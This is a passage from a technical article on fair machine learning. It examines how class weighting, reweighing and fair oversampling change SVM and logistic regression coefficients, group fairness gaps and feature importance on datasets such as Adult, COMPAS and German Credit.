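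Yang and colleagues tested both versions with logistic regression on seven datasets and four fairness measures, or 28 combinations. Uniform reduced unfairness by more than half in 17 of them and Diverse in 19, and neither made any measure worse than the unweighted model did. The effect on prediction was mixed. With Diverse, accuracy on Adult rose slightly, from 82.6 to 83.1 per cent, but AUC fell from 0.706 to 0.688 on COMPAS and from 0.866 to 0.825 on a dataset of law students.

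Influence-based weights depend on a person's features, so they are likely to change feature importance differently from reweighing. Under Fithian and Hastie's derivation, which also covers such weights, the shift in log-odds varies with those features. The weights can therefore move the coefficient on a proxy even when the model is correctly specified and includes the group column, whereas Kamiran and Calders's weights would not change it in that case. Li and Liu, like the IFFair team, judged their weights by prediction quality and group gaps, so their results do not show which coefficients moved, although the influence function estimates each training example's effect on the coefficients.

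## Balancing the classes for a support vector machine

Balancing the labels changes only the intercept of a well-specified logistic regression, but the effect on a support vector machine's coefficients has to be worked out separately.

### How a weight enters the machine

A constant C sets how much the losses count against the penalty on the coefficients. An example weight multiplies C for that one example, according to scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines*, a page in the manual of a widely used Python library. With β for the list of coefficients and w_i for the weight of example i, training minimises

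½ ‖β‖² + C × Σ w_i × max(0, 1 − y_i × score_i)

The hinge loss falls at a constant rate as an example's score improves, until the example reaches the edge of the margin and the loss is zero. Every example inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary therefore pulls on the coefficients with a force of C × w_i, however badly the model misjudges it. It pulls in the direction of its own features if y_i = +1 and in the opposite direction if y_i = −1. The penalty pulls the coefficients back towards zero. At the minimum these forces cancel, which gives the solution in what mathematicians call its dual form:

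β = Σ α_i y_i x_i, with 0 ≤ α_i ≤ C × w_i and Σ α_i y_i = 0

The number α_i is the contribution of example i. It is zero for an example beyond the margin and C × w_i for one inside the margin or misclassified. For an example on the edge of the margin, it can take any value between the two. The examples with a contribution above zero are the support vectors.

A weight thus only limits how much an example may contribute. Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2013), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, work out which sets of weights produce the same classifier. Each of k copies of an example can contribute up to C, so together they can contribute up to k × C, the same as one example with a weight of k.

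The intercept gives rise to the condition Σ α_i y_i = 0, which means that the α_i of the positive examples and those of the negative examples have equal sums. If only 10 per cent of borrowers repaid, they therefore supply half of the total α_i even without class weights.

### Four borrowers at two branches

Suppose a bank trains a separate classifier at each of two branches, using four past borrowers per branch. The ordinary feature is the number of years in the current job, and the group marker is 1 for members of a minority. Three of the four borrowers at each branch defaulted, and the two branches' data differ only in the group markers of those three.

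| Borrower | Outcome | Years in job | Marker, city branch | Marker, village branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | repaid | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | defaulted | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| R | defaulted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| S | defaulted | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With C = 0.6 and no weights, P and Q each contribute 0.6 at both branches, and R and S contribute nothing. In the city, P and Q have the same marker, so their contributions to the group coefficient cancel. The coefficient on years is 0.6 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.6.

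To balance the labels, the bank gives P a weight of 2 and each of the others a weight of 2/3, so that each class makes up half of the total weight. This raises the cap on P's contribution to 1.2 and lowers the cap on each of the others to 0.4. Q can no longer offset P by itself, so R must also contribute. In the city, P now contributes 0.64, Q 0.40 and R 0.24. Because R has a marker of 0, the markers no longer cancel, and the group coefficient is 0.64 − 0.40 = 0.24. In the village, R has the same marker as P, and the group coefficient falls from 0.60 to 0.40.

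| Training | Cap for P | Cap for Q, R and S | City: years, group | Village: years, group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 0.6, no weights | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60, 0 | 0.60, 0.60 |
| C = 0.6, balanced weights | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.88, 0.24 | 1.00, 0.40 |
| C = 0.6, P entered three times | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.92, 0.16 | 1.00, 0.60 |
| C = 10, no weights | 10 | 10 | 2.00, 0 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| C = 10, balanced weights | 20 | 6.7 | 2.00, 0 | 1.00, 1.00 |

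The same balancing step therefore creates a group coefficient at one branch and shrinks it at the other. The direction of the change depends on which borrowers are near the boundary. S is never near it, so even a weight of 1,000 on S would not change any number in the table.

Entering P three times also balances the classes, but it gives different results from balanced weights because the copies raise the total weight from four to six. To get identical coefficients, the bank would have to lower C to 0.4. A study that compares oversampling with class weights at a fixed C therefore also compares two penalty strengths.

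Lapin and colleagues note that the coefficients of a weighted SVM are always unique but the intercept sometimes is not. In the unweighted city classifier, any intercept from −2.2 to −1.6 gives the same total loss. Over that range, the score of P, the one borrower who repaid, goes from −0.4 to 0.2, so whether P would get a loan depends on an arbitrary choice inside the software.

### Separable data

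At C = 10 the weights have no effect, because a straight line separates P from the defaulters at both branches and every cap is higher than the required contributions, which are 2 in the city and 1 in the village. Both conditions are necessary. At C = 0.6 the data are still separable, but the caps limit the contributions, so the weights matter.

Logistic regression behaves similarly if training continues long after the model classifies every training example correctly. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021) prove in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* that on separable data the direction of its coefficients converges to the SVM solution whatever the class weights. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) found a similar pattern in neural networks, which can usually separate their training data. Class weights mattered early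 in training, but after enough training most ratios up to 256 to 1 made no visible difference.

Kini and colleagues recommend changing the margins instead of the weights, so that the classifier must keep one class, or one protected group, further from the boundary than the other. Unlike weights, these margins still affect the classifier when every training example is on the correct side of the boundary.

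Fairness datasets are rarely separable. A logistic regression on the Adult data misclassifies about one person in six, so many examples reach the cap on their contribution, and the weights matter. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports that on inseparable data a logistic regression assigned more test cases to the class with the higher weight. scikit-learn's LinearSVC squares the hinge loss, which removes the cap and makes each example's contribution proportional to its hinge loss, so the weights keep some influence at any finite C, even on separable data.

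### When leaving the data alone is best

An example with four points cannot show what balancing does on average. Obuchi and Tanaka (2024), in *When resampling/reweighting improves feature learning in imbalanced classification?*, analysed a model in which the direction that best tells the classes apart is known. Each class is a round Gaussian cloud in a space with N features, and the two centres lie on opposite sides of the origin, each at a distance of 1 from it. The best direction is the line through the centres. The number of features and the number of examples both grow without limit, while their ratio stays fixed (at 20 examples per feature in the main calculations). Estimation error therefore never disappears, whereas it would with unlimited data on a few features.

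The classifier minimises a loss in which one class has weight s and the other 1 − s, so s = ½ means no reweighting. The length of the coefficient vector is fixed, so training changes only its direction. Obuchi and Tanaka measured feature learning by the overlap, the cosine of the angle between the learned direction and the true one, which is 1 when the two match. They computed it for the zero-one loss, which counts errors, and for the log loss of logistic regression.

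When the clouds had equal variance and the boundary lay midway between the centres, the overlap was highest at s = ½ for both losses, whether the positive class was 50 or 20 per cent of the data. The algebra covers any loss that stays the same when the score and the label both change sign. Obuchi and Tanaka list the hinge loss among these, but they did no calculations with it. The algebra shows only that the overlap is flat at s = ½, and the evidence that this is a peak comes from the computed curves.

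The reason is that reflecting a negative example through the origin makes it statistically identical to a positive one. Every example therefore carries the same information about the direction, and unequal weights waste some of it. With 100 examples, 20 of them positive, balancing gives each positive four times the weight of each negative. If the direction is estimated by simply averaging the examples after reflecting the negatives, the weighted average is as noisy as an unweighted average of only 64 examples.

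The advice changes without this symmetry. In one calculation, the positive cloud had twice the standard deviation of the negative one, and the boundary was fixed midway between them. It was then best to give more weight to the negative class, even when it was already the majority. The log loss gave an odd result on unbalanced data when training also chose the intercept. The overlap was highest when the minority class had no weight and the intercept went to minus infinity. Such a classifier would have a good direction but be useless for decisions. When the intercept was instead chosen to maximise the overlap, the weights made very little difference.

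These results come from the replica method of statistical physics, which is not mathematically rigorous. The calculation requires the average of a logarithm over all possible datasets. The method instead computes a simpler average for a whole number n of copies of the system, then takes n to zero as if it were continuous. It also assumes that all copies are interchangeable. There is still good reason to trust the results, because simulations with 400 features and the log loss agreed closely with the formulas, and Obuchi and Tanaka cite a rigorous proof for a very similar model with convex losses.

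A later paper by Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, supports part of this account with full proofs for the SVM itself. It studies the same kind of Gaussian clouds, with equal variances. For separable data, the paper proves that demanding a wider margin for the minority class changes the intercept but not the coefficients. (Kini and colleagues' linear model has no separate intercept, so there the coefficients must change.) The best margin ratio puts the boundary midway between the centres and makes the two classes' error rates equal. More severe imbalance still makes the learned direction worse, and no choice of margins corrects this. Lyu and colleagues rebalanced margins rather than example weights, so they do not directly test the claim that s = ½ is best.

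### Resampling and reweighting in stochastic training

Duplicating an example and weighting it lead to the same optimum, but large models are usually trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the coefficients after each example or small batch. Resampling uses the rare examples more often, whereas reweighting uses them at their natural rate but takes a larger step for each. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why Resampling Outperforms Reweighting for Correcting Sampling Bias with Stochastic Gradients*, point out that the average step is the same but its variance differs. Suppose 10 per cent of borrowers repaid and the bank wants them to count for half. Reweighting multiplies the steps for those borrowers by 5 and the steps for everyone else by 0.56. If all steps would otherwise be equally long, the mean squared step is 2.8 times as large as under resampling. In An and colleagues' theoretical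 examples, the loss has two minima, and the extra noise can push training out of the better one. The SVM's loss is convex, so it has no worse minimum, and the noise can only slow training or keep the coefficients fluctuating around the solution.

Resampling and reweighting can give noticeably different results in practice. An and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict which bank customers would open a deposit, and its AUC averaged 0.952 with resampling and 0.931 with reweighting. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, found that translation models learned a rare language faster with resampling but also overfitted it more easily. With enough training, both methods reached the same validation loss. An SVM solver that finds the exact optimum avoids this difference. If a stochastic solver stops early, duplicated and weighted data may give different coefficients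 on sex or race because training is unfinished.

### What happens to a protected attribute

In the Gaussian model, class weights affect the direction of the coefficient vector only through sampling noise, so with unlimited data the SVM would find the true direction whatever the weights. Any other direction adds variation to the scores that is unrelated to the label, and with a convex loss this variation can only raise the average loss. This also holds for correlated features if both classes have the same covariances and the penalty is negligible. Balancing the labels may then change the intercept and the length of the coefficient vector, but not the ratios between coefficients.

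If sex helps to separate the classes, the true direction has a nonzero entry for sex. A method that learns the direction better brings the coefficient on sex closer to that entry, which may make the coefficient larger. Real data depart from the Gaussian model, so the coefficient can move either way, as it did at the two branches.

Label weights also don't remove the association between group and outcome. Among the 1,000 borrowers in the earlier loan table, the odds of repayment were 4 to 1 for men and 1 to 1 for women. Balancing the labels multiplies both odds by 0.47, so men's odds are still four times women's. The weighted repayment rates are 65 per cent for men and 32 per cent for women, which widens the gap from 30 to 33 percentage points. Kamiran and Calders's reweighing would close this gap. There is therefore no general reason to expect balancing by label alone to produce a smaller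 coefficient on a protected attribute. If the coefficient does get smaller, the analyst should first check whether the total weight, and with it the effective C, has changed.

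## Fair oversampling on credit, income and recidivism data

Balancing the labels alone leaves the link between group and outcome in place, so a natural next step is to balance them separately within each group. Dablain, Krawczyk and Chawla (2022), in the preprint *Towards A Holistic View of Bias in Machine Learning*, proposed an oversampling method that does this and compared feature importance before and after. The journal *Discover Data* published a revised version under the same title (Dablain, Krawczyk and Chawla, 2024). Both versions report the same fairness results for the method, but they describe its effect on feature importance differently. Together they nearly provide the check that Cesaro and Cozman found missing in 2019.

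### How the method builds its training data

Fair oversampling first sorts the training examples into four subgroups by sex and label. In Adult, the rarer label is an income above $50,000. Only 1,769 women have it and 14,423 do not, compared with 9,918 and 22,732 men. The method creates synthetic high earners until each sex has as many high earners as low earners. That takes 12,654 new women and 12,814 new men. (These counts are for the whole dataset. The experiments used five-fold cross-validation, so each training set held 80 per cent of it.)

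The procedure starts with the sex that needs fewer new examples, which in Adult is women. It creates each synthetic woman as SMOTE would, using only high-earning women as starting points and neighbours. For each synthetic man, it starts from a high-earning man but picks neighbours from all high earners, including women. A synthetic man can therefore have a value such as 0.7 in the "male" column.

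In the published version, Dablain and colleagues call this mixing "feature blurring". They argue that it makes the sexes harder for the classifier to tell apart, so it has to rely on other features. This argument applies only to the procedure as the text describes it, because the preprint's pseudocode is different. The pseudocode draws the second group's neighbours from that group alone, so no mixing would occur, and its formula places each new example on the far side of the starting point instead of between the two neighbours.

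Even there, blurring probably does little on Adult. In the original data, 85 per cent of high earners and 61 per cent of low earners are men. Equal counts within each sex bring both figures to 61 per cent without any blurring, which removes the association between being male and earning more. Women make up 15 per cent of the real high earners, so if the nearest neighbours took no account of sex, the new men would have an average "male" value of about 0.92. That would lower the average among all high earners from 0.61 to 0.59 and make the association slightly negative.

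Fair oversampling splits the labels evenly within each sex, so sex alone no longer predicts the label. Men still outnumber women, and in that sense the method does not balance protected features, according to the published version. Kamiran and Calders's weights also stop sex alone from predicting the label, but they keep the overall base rate.

The next table shows the results of this arithmetic for all three datasets. The last column is the difference between the sexes in the log-odds of the rarer label before the method removes it.

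| Dataset | Rarer label | Women with it | Men with it | Rows added | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | income above $50,000 | 10.9% | 30.4% | 25,468 (52%) | 1.27 |
| COMPAS | reoffended | 35.7% | 47.3% | 712 (10%) | 0.48 |
| German Credit | bad credit | 35.2% | 27.7% | 400 (40%) | 0.35 |

In COMPAS and German Credit the rarer label is the unfavourable one, so the synthetic people there are reoffenders and bad borrowers.

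### Results for both classifiers

Dablain and colleagues trained SVMs and logistic regressions on the original data and on versions processed with SMOTE, reweighing, fair oversampling or the Disparate Impact Remover, which edits feature values so that the groups' distributions match.

They define "equal odds" as the sum of the differences in true positive and false positive rates, but the reported values appear to be the true positive rate gap alone. For the SVM on the original Adult data, "equal odds" is 0.311 and the true negative rate gap, which always equals the false positive rate gap in size, is 0.067. The average of these two values is 0.189, which matches the value reported for average odds.

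The study also reports two kinds of average. The first keeps the signs, so a gap in favour of men and a gap in favour of women partly cancel. By that measure, the SVM's average odds gap on Adult was 0.189 on the original data, 0.309 with SMOTE, 0.063 with reweighing and 0.021 with fair oversampling. The second uses absolute values, which doubles the figure for fair oversampling to 0.042 and hardly changes the rest. The table below gives the absolute version, with balanced accuracy in brackets.

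| Classifier and dataset | Original data | SMOTE | Reweighing | Fair oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, Adult | 0.189 (0.705) | 0.309 (0.804) | 0.064 (0.767) | 0.042 (0.794) |
| SVM, COMPAS | 0.202 (0.664) | 0.218 (0.670) | 0.035 (0.645) | 0.025 (0.668) |
| SVM, German Credit | 0.105 (0.649) | 0.053 (0.706) | 0.049 (0.688) | 0.031 (0.700) |
| Logistic regression, Adult | 0.196 (0.677) | 0.324 (0.760) | 0.011 (0.694) | 0.016 (0.735) |
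| Logistic regression, COMPAS | 0.213 (0.665) | 0.227 (0.673) | 0.029 (0.667) | 0.028 (0.667) |
| Logistic regression, German Credit | 0.108 (0.647) | 0.087 (0.716) | 0.068 (0.610) | 0.056 (0.714) |

Fair oversampling narrowed the gap by 48 to 92 per cent in all six cases, and balanced accuracy rose each time. The German Credit results are weak evidence because the dataset's sex column is invalid. The improvements on Adult and COMPAS are large enough to take seriously.

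Fair oversampling's advantage over reweighing is less clear. With logistic regression, the two methods differ by at most 0.005 on Adult and COMPAS, and the tables include no measure of variation between runs. With the SVM on Adult, which method is better depends on which errors matter. Reweighing left a true positive rate gap of 0.010 and a false positive rate gap of 0.117, while fair oversampling left gaps of 0.060 and 0.025. A bank concerned mainly about overlooking good applicants would prefer reweighing here.

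Fair oversampling has clearly better balanced accuracy on Adult than reweighing, probably because it raises high earners' share of the training data to half. Reweighing leaves them at 24 per cent of the total weight, so a classifier with a 50 per cent threshold still misses many of them. Weighting each high-earning woman by 8.15 and each high-earning man by 2.29 would produce the same totals as fair oversampling without synthetic people. The study did not include this comparison, so its results cannot show whether interpolation adds anything.

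The published version adds a comparison with Fair Class Balancing, which combines a variant of SMOTE with the removal of examples near the decision boundary. This comparison is unreliable because the figures reported for this method are inconsistent. For the SVM on Adult, its two gaps are 0.164 and 0.012, which average 0.088, but the reported average is 0.032.

In another experiment, Dablain and colleagues removed increasing numbers of people from the smaller subgroups before training an SVM. They acknowledge that as the imbalance grew, the gaps between groups became less stable with fair oversampling than with competing methods. They suggest that the other models looked stable because they increasingly favoured the majority class. Fair oversampling may also have become less stable because it was generating many synthetic people from only a few real ones.

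### Why SMOTE can widen the gap

SMOTE gave the best balanced accuracy in all six cases, but it widened the gap between men and women on Adult and COMPAS with both classifiers. Dablain and colleagues attribute the wider gap to SMOTE balancing the classes without regard to group.

On Adult, SMOTE adds as many rows as fair oversampling, 25,468. But it picks its starting points from all high earners, regardless of sex, so about 85 per cent of the new examples are generated from men's records. The share of high earners in the training data rises from 11 to about 28 per cent among women and from 30 to about 58 per cent among men, which widens the gap between the sexes from 19.5 to 30 percentage points. The SVM's true positive rate gap hardly changed, but its false positive rate gap rose from 0.067 to 0.293. On COMPAS, where the labels are nearly balanced before oversampling, the same calculation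 gives a rise from 11.6 to 11.9 points, and the measured gaps also rose only slightly.

The two methods therefore use the same number of synthetic examples and reach the same overall label balance, yet on Adult one widened the SVM's gap by 64 per cent and the other cut it by 78 per cent. They differ in how many synthetic examples each sex receives and in where the neighbours come from. The number each sex receives is the more plausible cause, since blurring can move the averages only a little.

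Other researchers have designed methods to avoid the same problem. Lammers, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Continuous Fair SMOTE*, state that a version of SMOTE for data streams often introduces bias as a side effect, and they counter it by balancing the groups while oversampling. Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies (2021) use interpolation to equalise the number of examples in each combination of group and label, then delete training examples that they judge to be biased. Few studies have measured the problem directly, at least in medicine. Intharah and colleagues searched PubMed for studies that measured harms of oversampling and found 27 that qualified, only five of which compared a disparity between groups.

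*FAWOS* (Salazar, Santos and colleagues, 2021) can also equalise the groups, with a smaller intervention. It adds only favourable examples from disadvantaged groups, until their ratio of favourable to unfavourable labels matches the advantaged group's. By this rule, Adult would need about 4,524 new examples of high-earning women and none of men, though Salazar and colleagues consider their algorithm too slow for a dataset of that size. The labels would stay unbalanced overall, so the model would miss the gain in balanced accuracy that comes from an even split of labels.

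Their experiments also compare interpolation with copying, which Dablain and colleagues did not do. They trained five types of classifier on German Credit and on the promotion exam results of 118 firefighters. Their interpolation method produced smaller group gaps than both the original data and random copies in seven of ten cases, four of them statistically significant. Copying produced the smallest gaps in two. On the firefighter data, logistic regression barely improved. The comparison is somewhat biased towards interpolation, because they tried several settings for their own method and reported the fairest, while copying had only one.

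### Two accounts of feature importance

In the SVM that the preprint examines, the importance of the applicant's checking account rose from 0.06 to 0.10 on German Credit, and the features for other debtors and instalment credit moved into second and third place. On Adult, the importance of marital status, capital gains, age, sex and years of education changed, although the text does not give the direction of these changes. Feature importance changed little on COMPAS.

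COMPAS may have changed little because the method enlarged it by only 10 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for German Credit and 52 per cent for Adult. Dablain and colleagues suggest instead that the reason is that COMPAS has fewer features than the other two datasets, but they list 28 features for COMPAS, 20 for German Credit and 14 for Adult.

The preprint then uses maps made with t-SNE, a technique that plots high-dimensional data in two dimensions while trying to keep near neighbours close together. On the map of the Adult data, women formed two clusters inside the region of men before oversampling and six afterwards. The preprint infers that the classifier now distinguishes men from women with less certainty. This is weak evidence, because synthetic examples lie close to the real ones they come from, so adding thousands of them can create new clusters by itself. The maps also depend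 only on the data, and a linear classifier can still separate men from women by the sex column, however many clusters a map shows.

The published version drops this argument and turns to logistic regression. It measures each feature's importance by the absolute value of its coefficient, averaged over the five training runs. Every coefficient grew except the one for sex. Dablain and colleagues conclude that fair oversampling makes the model less biased by reducing the importance of the protected attribute.

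The SVM results on COMPAS don't fit that conclusion well. The average gap fell from 0.202 to 0.025, the largest relative improvement of the three SVMs, although feature importance hardly changed. One possible reason is that nearly half of the defendants in COMPAS reoffended, so many scores probably lie near the threshold, where a small change in one coefficient can reverse a decision. Such a change may not show up in importance scores, and it would not have in the simulated medical classifier, where group was the least important feature throughout.

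### The coefficient on sex had to change

The coefficient on sex falls largely because of how the method builds its data. In a well-specified logistic regression with a sex column, giving both sexes the same share of each label lowers the coefficient on "male" by the original difference in log-odds between men and women, through the same shift as in reweighing. On Adult, the drop is 1.27. It would occur even if the analyst only copied existing people, without blurring their data.

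As with reweighing, this does not necessarily bring the coefficient closer to zero. A coefficient of 1.5 becomes 0.23. A coefficient of 0.8 becomes −0.47, so being male now lowers the score. A coefficient of 0.3 becomes −0.97, which makes sex more important than before. The published version reports absolute values, which hide any change of sign. The smaller coefficient it reports for sex could therefore mean that the model has nearly stopped using sex or that it now uses sex in the opposite direction.

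The study also compared importance only between models trained on the original data and models trained with fair oversampling. Reweighing removes the same association, so if the published explanation is right, it should also shrink the coefficient on sex and leave a similarly small gap. SMOTE keeps the association, so it should do neither. Dablain and colleagues had trained all of these models, and comparing their coefficients would have shown whether importance and the gap change together across methods. The evidence is limited to fair oversampling, where both fell in three logistic regressions, one of them trained on an invalid sex column.

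### Why the other coefficients might have grown

Equal label shares do not explain why the remaining coefficients grew. In a well-specified logistic regression without a penalty, weights that depend only on group and label do not change those coefficients. Several mechanisms could be responsible, but the study tested none of them.

One possible cause is the L2 penalty. The experiments used scikit-learn, according to *Fair-Over-Sampling*, dd1github's page for the study's source code. Scikit-learn's logistic regression adds an L2 penalty (half the sum of the squared coefficients) to C times the sum of the log losses. As with the SVM, extra rows therefore weaken the penalty relative to the data, and the coefficients can move further from zero even if the new rows are exact copies.

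This depends on how the software defines the objective. *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (2026) shows that oversampling the smaller groups and giving them more weight lead to the same expected objective when the loss is averaged over the rows. If the software adds the penalty to this average loss, extra rows no longer weaken the penalty.

Suppose a feature takes two values equally often, and the label is positive for 75 per cent of people with the higher value and 25 per cent of those with the lower one. C has its default value of 1. The table shows the size of the effect when the analyst enlarges the dataset by half without changing these shares.

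| Standard deviation of the feature | Coefficient without a penalty | With 1,000 rows | With 1,500 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.099 | 1.093 | 1.095 |
| 0.1 | 10.99 | 7.37 | 8.24 |

The extra rows barely change the coefficient of a standardised feature, but they increase the coefficient of a feature measured on a much narrower scale by 12 per cent. The effect is smaller in large datasets. With Adult's training set of about 39,000 rows, the narrow-scale feature's coefficient would grow by less than 1 per cent. A weaker penalty might therefore explain some of the growth on German Credit, but it is unlikely to explain much on Adult unless the study used a far smaller C.

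Interpolation is another candidate, because a point between two people is usually less extreme than the people themselves. If the two are unrelated, the synthetic examples have the same mean as the original data but only two thirds of the variance. Interpolating between near neighbours usually loses less variance because they resemble each other. Intharah and colleagues cite work by Blagus and Lusa that found unchanged class means and reduced variability in high-dimensional data.

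Less spread within a class makes the two classes look better separated, which increases a linear classifier's coefficients. In a simple model with two bell-shaped classes, the best coefficient is the difference between the class means divided by the variance within the classes. Synthetic records make up 69 per cent of the high earners in the enlarged Adult data. If their variance were two thirds of the real figure, the average variance within the two classes would fall by 11 per cent, and the coefficients would grow by about 13 per cent. The same calculation gives 10 per cent for German Credit and 3 per cent for COMPAS. Unlike the penalty, this effect would be as strong in large datasets as in small ones.

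The model may also fit badly. Balancing the labels then changes which people influence the fit most, as in the example of oatmeal and family history, and coefficients can move in either direction. Rebalancing can change feature importance even where no protected attribute is involved, as it did in a study of software defect prediction that Intharah and colleagues cite.

The coefficients of the SMOTE models would help distinguish between these explanations. Their training data had the same number of extra rows, the same label balance and much the same interpolation, but it kept the association between sex and income. If their coefficients also grew, the growth would not be due to fairness.

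### What happens to marital status

If every coefficient except that of sex grew, the coefficients of proxies for sex grew too. In Adult, marital status is an obvious proxy, because many more of the men than of the women in the dataset are married. Larger coefficients do not necessarily mean that the model relies more on the proxies, because multiplying all the coefficients and the intercept by 1.2 would leave every decision at the 50 per cent threshold unchanged. But the growth rules out the most reassuring interpretation, that the model has stopped using information about sex.

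A proxy for sex can gain importance even as men's and women's average scores move closer together. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60 per cent of men and 15 per cent of women are married, and that a logistic regression has a coefficient of 1.0 on being married and 0.8 on being male. These two features raise men's average score above women's by 0.45 + 0.80 = 1.25. After fair oversampling, the coefficients are 1.2 on being married and −0.47 on being male, so the difference falls to 0.54 − 0.47 = 0.07.

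The model now penalises men to offset the advantage they get from being married more often. A chart of absolute values would hide this, showing only that sex fell from 0.80 to 0.47 and marriage rose from 1.0 to 1.2. A reader might conclude that the model now ignores sex and judges people on other grounds. If someone then suppressed the remaining importance of sex, a difference of 0.54 would return.

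The outcome is different when the sex column is absent from the start. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, derive how the log-odds of the best possible classifier change when the analyst adds positive examples from the group with the lower base rate until the two rates match. For a person with features x, the log-odds rise by

ln(1 + (OR − 1) × ω(x))

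OR is the ratio between the two groups' odds of a positive label, which is 3.56 in the Adult data. ω(x) is the disadvantaged group's share of the positive examples with features x. In Adult, that group is women, and one feature records whether a person is a husband or a wife. Almost all high-earning husbands are men, so ω is close to 0 for husbands and their log-odds barely change. For wives, ω is close to 1 and their log-odds rise by about ln 3.56, or 1.27. Fair oversampling also balances the labels, which adds the same constant to everyone's log-odds. If the model has no sex column to absorb the change, the advantage of husbands over wives therefore shrinks by about 1.27.

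Dablain and colleagues kept the sex column, so, as in the two-district example, there was no reason to expect the proxies to lose importance.

Ma and colleagues also tested a stricter form of balancing, which makes all four combinations of group and label equally large, on models without the group column. In their main simulation, a logistic regression trained on the raw data had a true positive rate gap of 0.280. Balancing reduced it to 0.236 with weights and 0.214 with SMOTE. Searching for the best number of synthetic examples in each combination, with a limit on the loss of accuracy, reduced the gap to 0.145 with SMOTE. On COMPAS, where the predictors included neither sex nor race, balancing narrowed the gap between men and women, and the search narrowed it further.

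Ma and colleagues point out that full balancing may not close the gap, because it equalises subgroup sizes but not the features of the people in them. If women with a positive label have lower-scoring features than men with one, a classifier without sex as an input will still wrongly classify more of them as negative. That may be why so much of the gap remained in their simulation, while fair oversampling almost closed it on Adult and COMPAS. The datasets and measures differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that the coefficient on sex was offsetting the effect of the proxies.

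## Shapley values before and after a fairness correction

Dablain and colleagues compared coefficients before and after applying a single method. Two other studies ranked features by their Shapley values, which also allows comparisons with decision trees and neural networks. Cesaro and Cozman (2019) studied reweighing. Anderson and Visweswaran (2025) studied exponentiated gradient reduction, which retrains a classifier many times on differently weighted data, in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*.

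### Reweighing on four datasets

Cesaro and Cozman trained logistic regression, random forest and gradient boosting models (the last two combine many decision trees) on Adult, German Credit, COMPAS and a dataset of credit card clients in Taiwan. They trained each model with and without Kamiran and Calders's weights, which gave twelve before-and-after comparisons. The protected attribute was age in German Credit, race in COMPAS and sex in the Taiwanese data. For Adult, the paper lists sex in its description of the datasets but race in its discussion of the results, so it is unclear whether all the Adult figures concern the same attribute.

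The researchers measured group fairness in two ways. Disparate impact is the unprivileged group's rate of positive predictions divided by the privileged group's, so 1 means parity. Equality of opportunity is the difference between the groups' true positive rates. A third measure, consistency, compares each person's prediction with those for the people most similar to them on attributes other than the protected one.

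For feature importance they used the mean absolute Shapley value, which ranks the features, and a signed difference between the groups:

D = mean Shapley value in the unprivileged group − mean Shapley value in the privileged group

A negative D for race means that the model's use of race favours the privileged group. The paper says a D close to one indicates fairness, but this must be a mistake for zero.

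In a logistic regression, D is −β, where β is the coefficient on belonging to the privileged group. Let q be that group's share of the population. With independent features, the Shapley value of group membership is β(1 − q) for a privileged person and −βq for an unprivileged one, so D = −βq − β(1 − q) = −β. The mean absolute Shapley value is 2q(1 − q)|β|, which also depends on the groups' sizes.

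Reweighing never lowered disparate impact, the equality of opportunity difference or D in the twelve comparisons. In several, the equality of opportunity difference and D went from negative to positive. The protected attribute lost importance on every dataset except COMPAS. Results were closest to ideal on the Taiwanese data and on German Credit with gradient boosting. There, the true positive rates became almost equal, and both D and the importance of the protected attribute approached zero, but disparate impact still wasn't close to 1.

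Cesaro and Cozman conclude that D is directly related to equality of opportunity, and less closely to disparate impact. They base this on a scatter plot and report no correlation coefficient. The relation is unsurprising, at least for logistic regression, because reweighing raises the unprivileged group's scores and lowers the privileged group's, which increases both D and the unprivileged group's relative true positive rate. A stronger test would be to check whether models with a larger change in D also had a larger change in their error rates.

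### Why race changed sign on Adult

The paper's most detailed example is a logistic regression on the Adult dataset, reweighed by race. Before reweighing, race was the 17th most important feature, and being white raised the predicted chance of a high income. Afterwards, race was no longer among the top twenty, and being white lowered that chance.

The log-odds shift derived for the simulation by Ionescu and colleagues explains the reversal. In Adult, 25.4 per cent of white people and 15.3 per cent of non-white people have a high income, according to *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026). Reweighing to a common rate lowers the log-odds of a high income by 0.08 for white people and raises them by 0.55 for non-white people. The coefficient on being white therefore falls by 0.63, the crude difference in log-odds between the groups.

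If the original coefficient was 0.50, for example, reweighing changed it to −0.13. For reweighing to reverse the sign and reduce the importance, the original coefficient must have been between about 0.32 and 0.63. This range is approximate because it assumes a well-specified model. The new negative coefficient offsets part of the advantage that white people still get from the other features. Even with the reversed coefficient, the non-white group may still receive fewer positive predictions than the white group, and disparate impact did not rise above 1 in any of the twelve comparisons.

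Race also ranks low partly because most people in the dataset are white. In the cleaned version of Adult used in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021), the figure is 86 per cent. With a coefficient of 0.50, race raises a white person's score by 0.07 relative to the average and lowers a non-white person's by 0.43. The mean absolute Shapley value is therefore 0.12, compared with 0.25 for the same coefficient on a feature that splits the population evenly. As in the simulated medical classifier, a feature can rank low overall and still have a large effect on a minority's scores.

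Age rose from 6th to 4th place. Reweighing by race should not change the coefficient on age if the model fits well, but the model probably doesn't fit well here. Le Quy and colleagues note that many people under 25 or over 60 earn less than $50,000, and a single coefficient cannot capture income that rises and then falls with age. Reweighing can then change the coefficient on age, much as balancing changed the one on oatmeal. The rise may also be trivial, because neighbouring features often have similar Shapley values and the paper gives no margin of error for the ranks.

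### The exception on COMPAS

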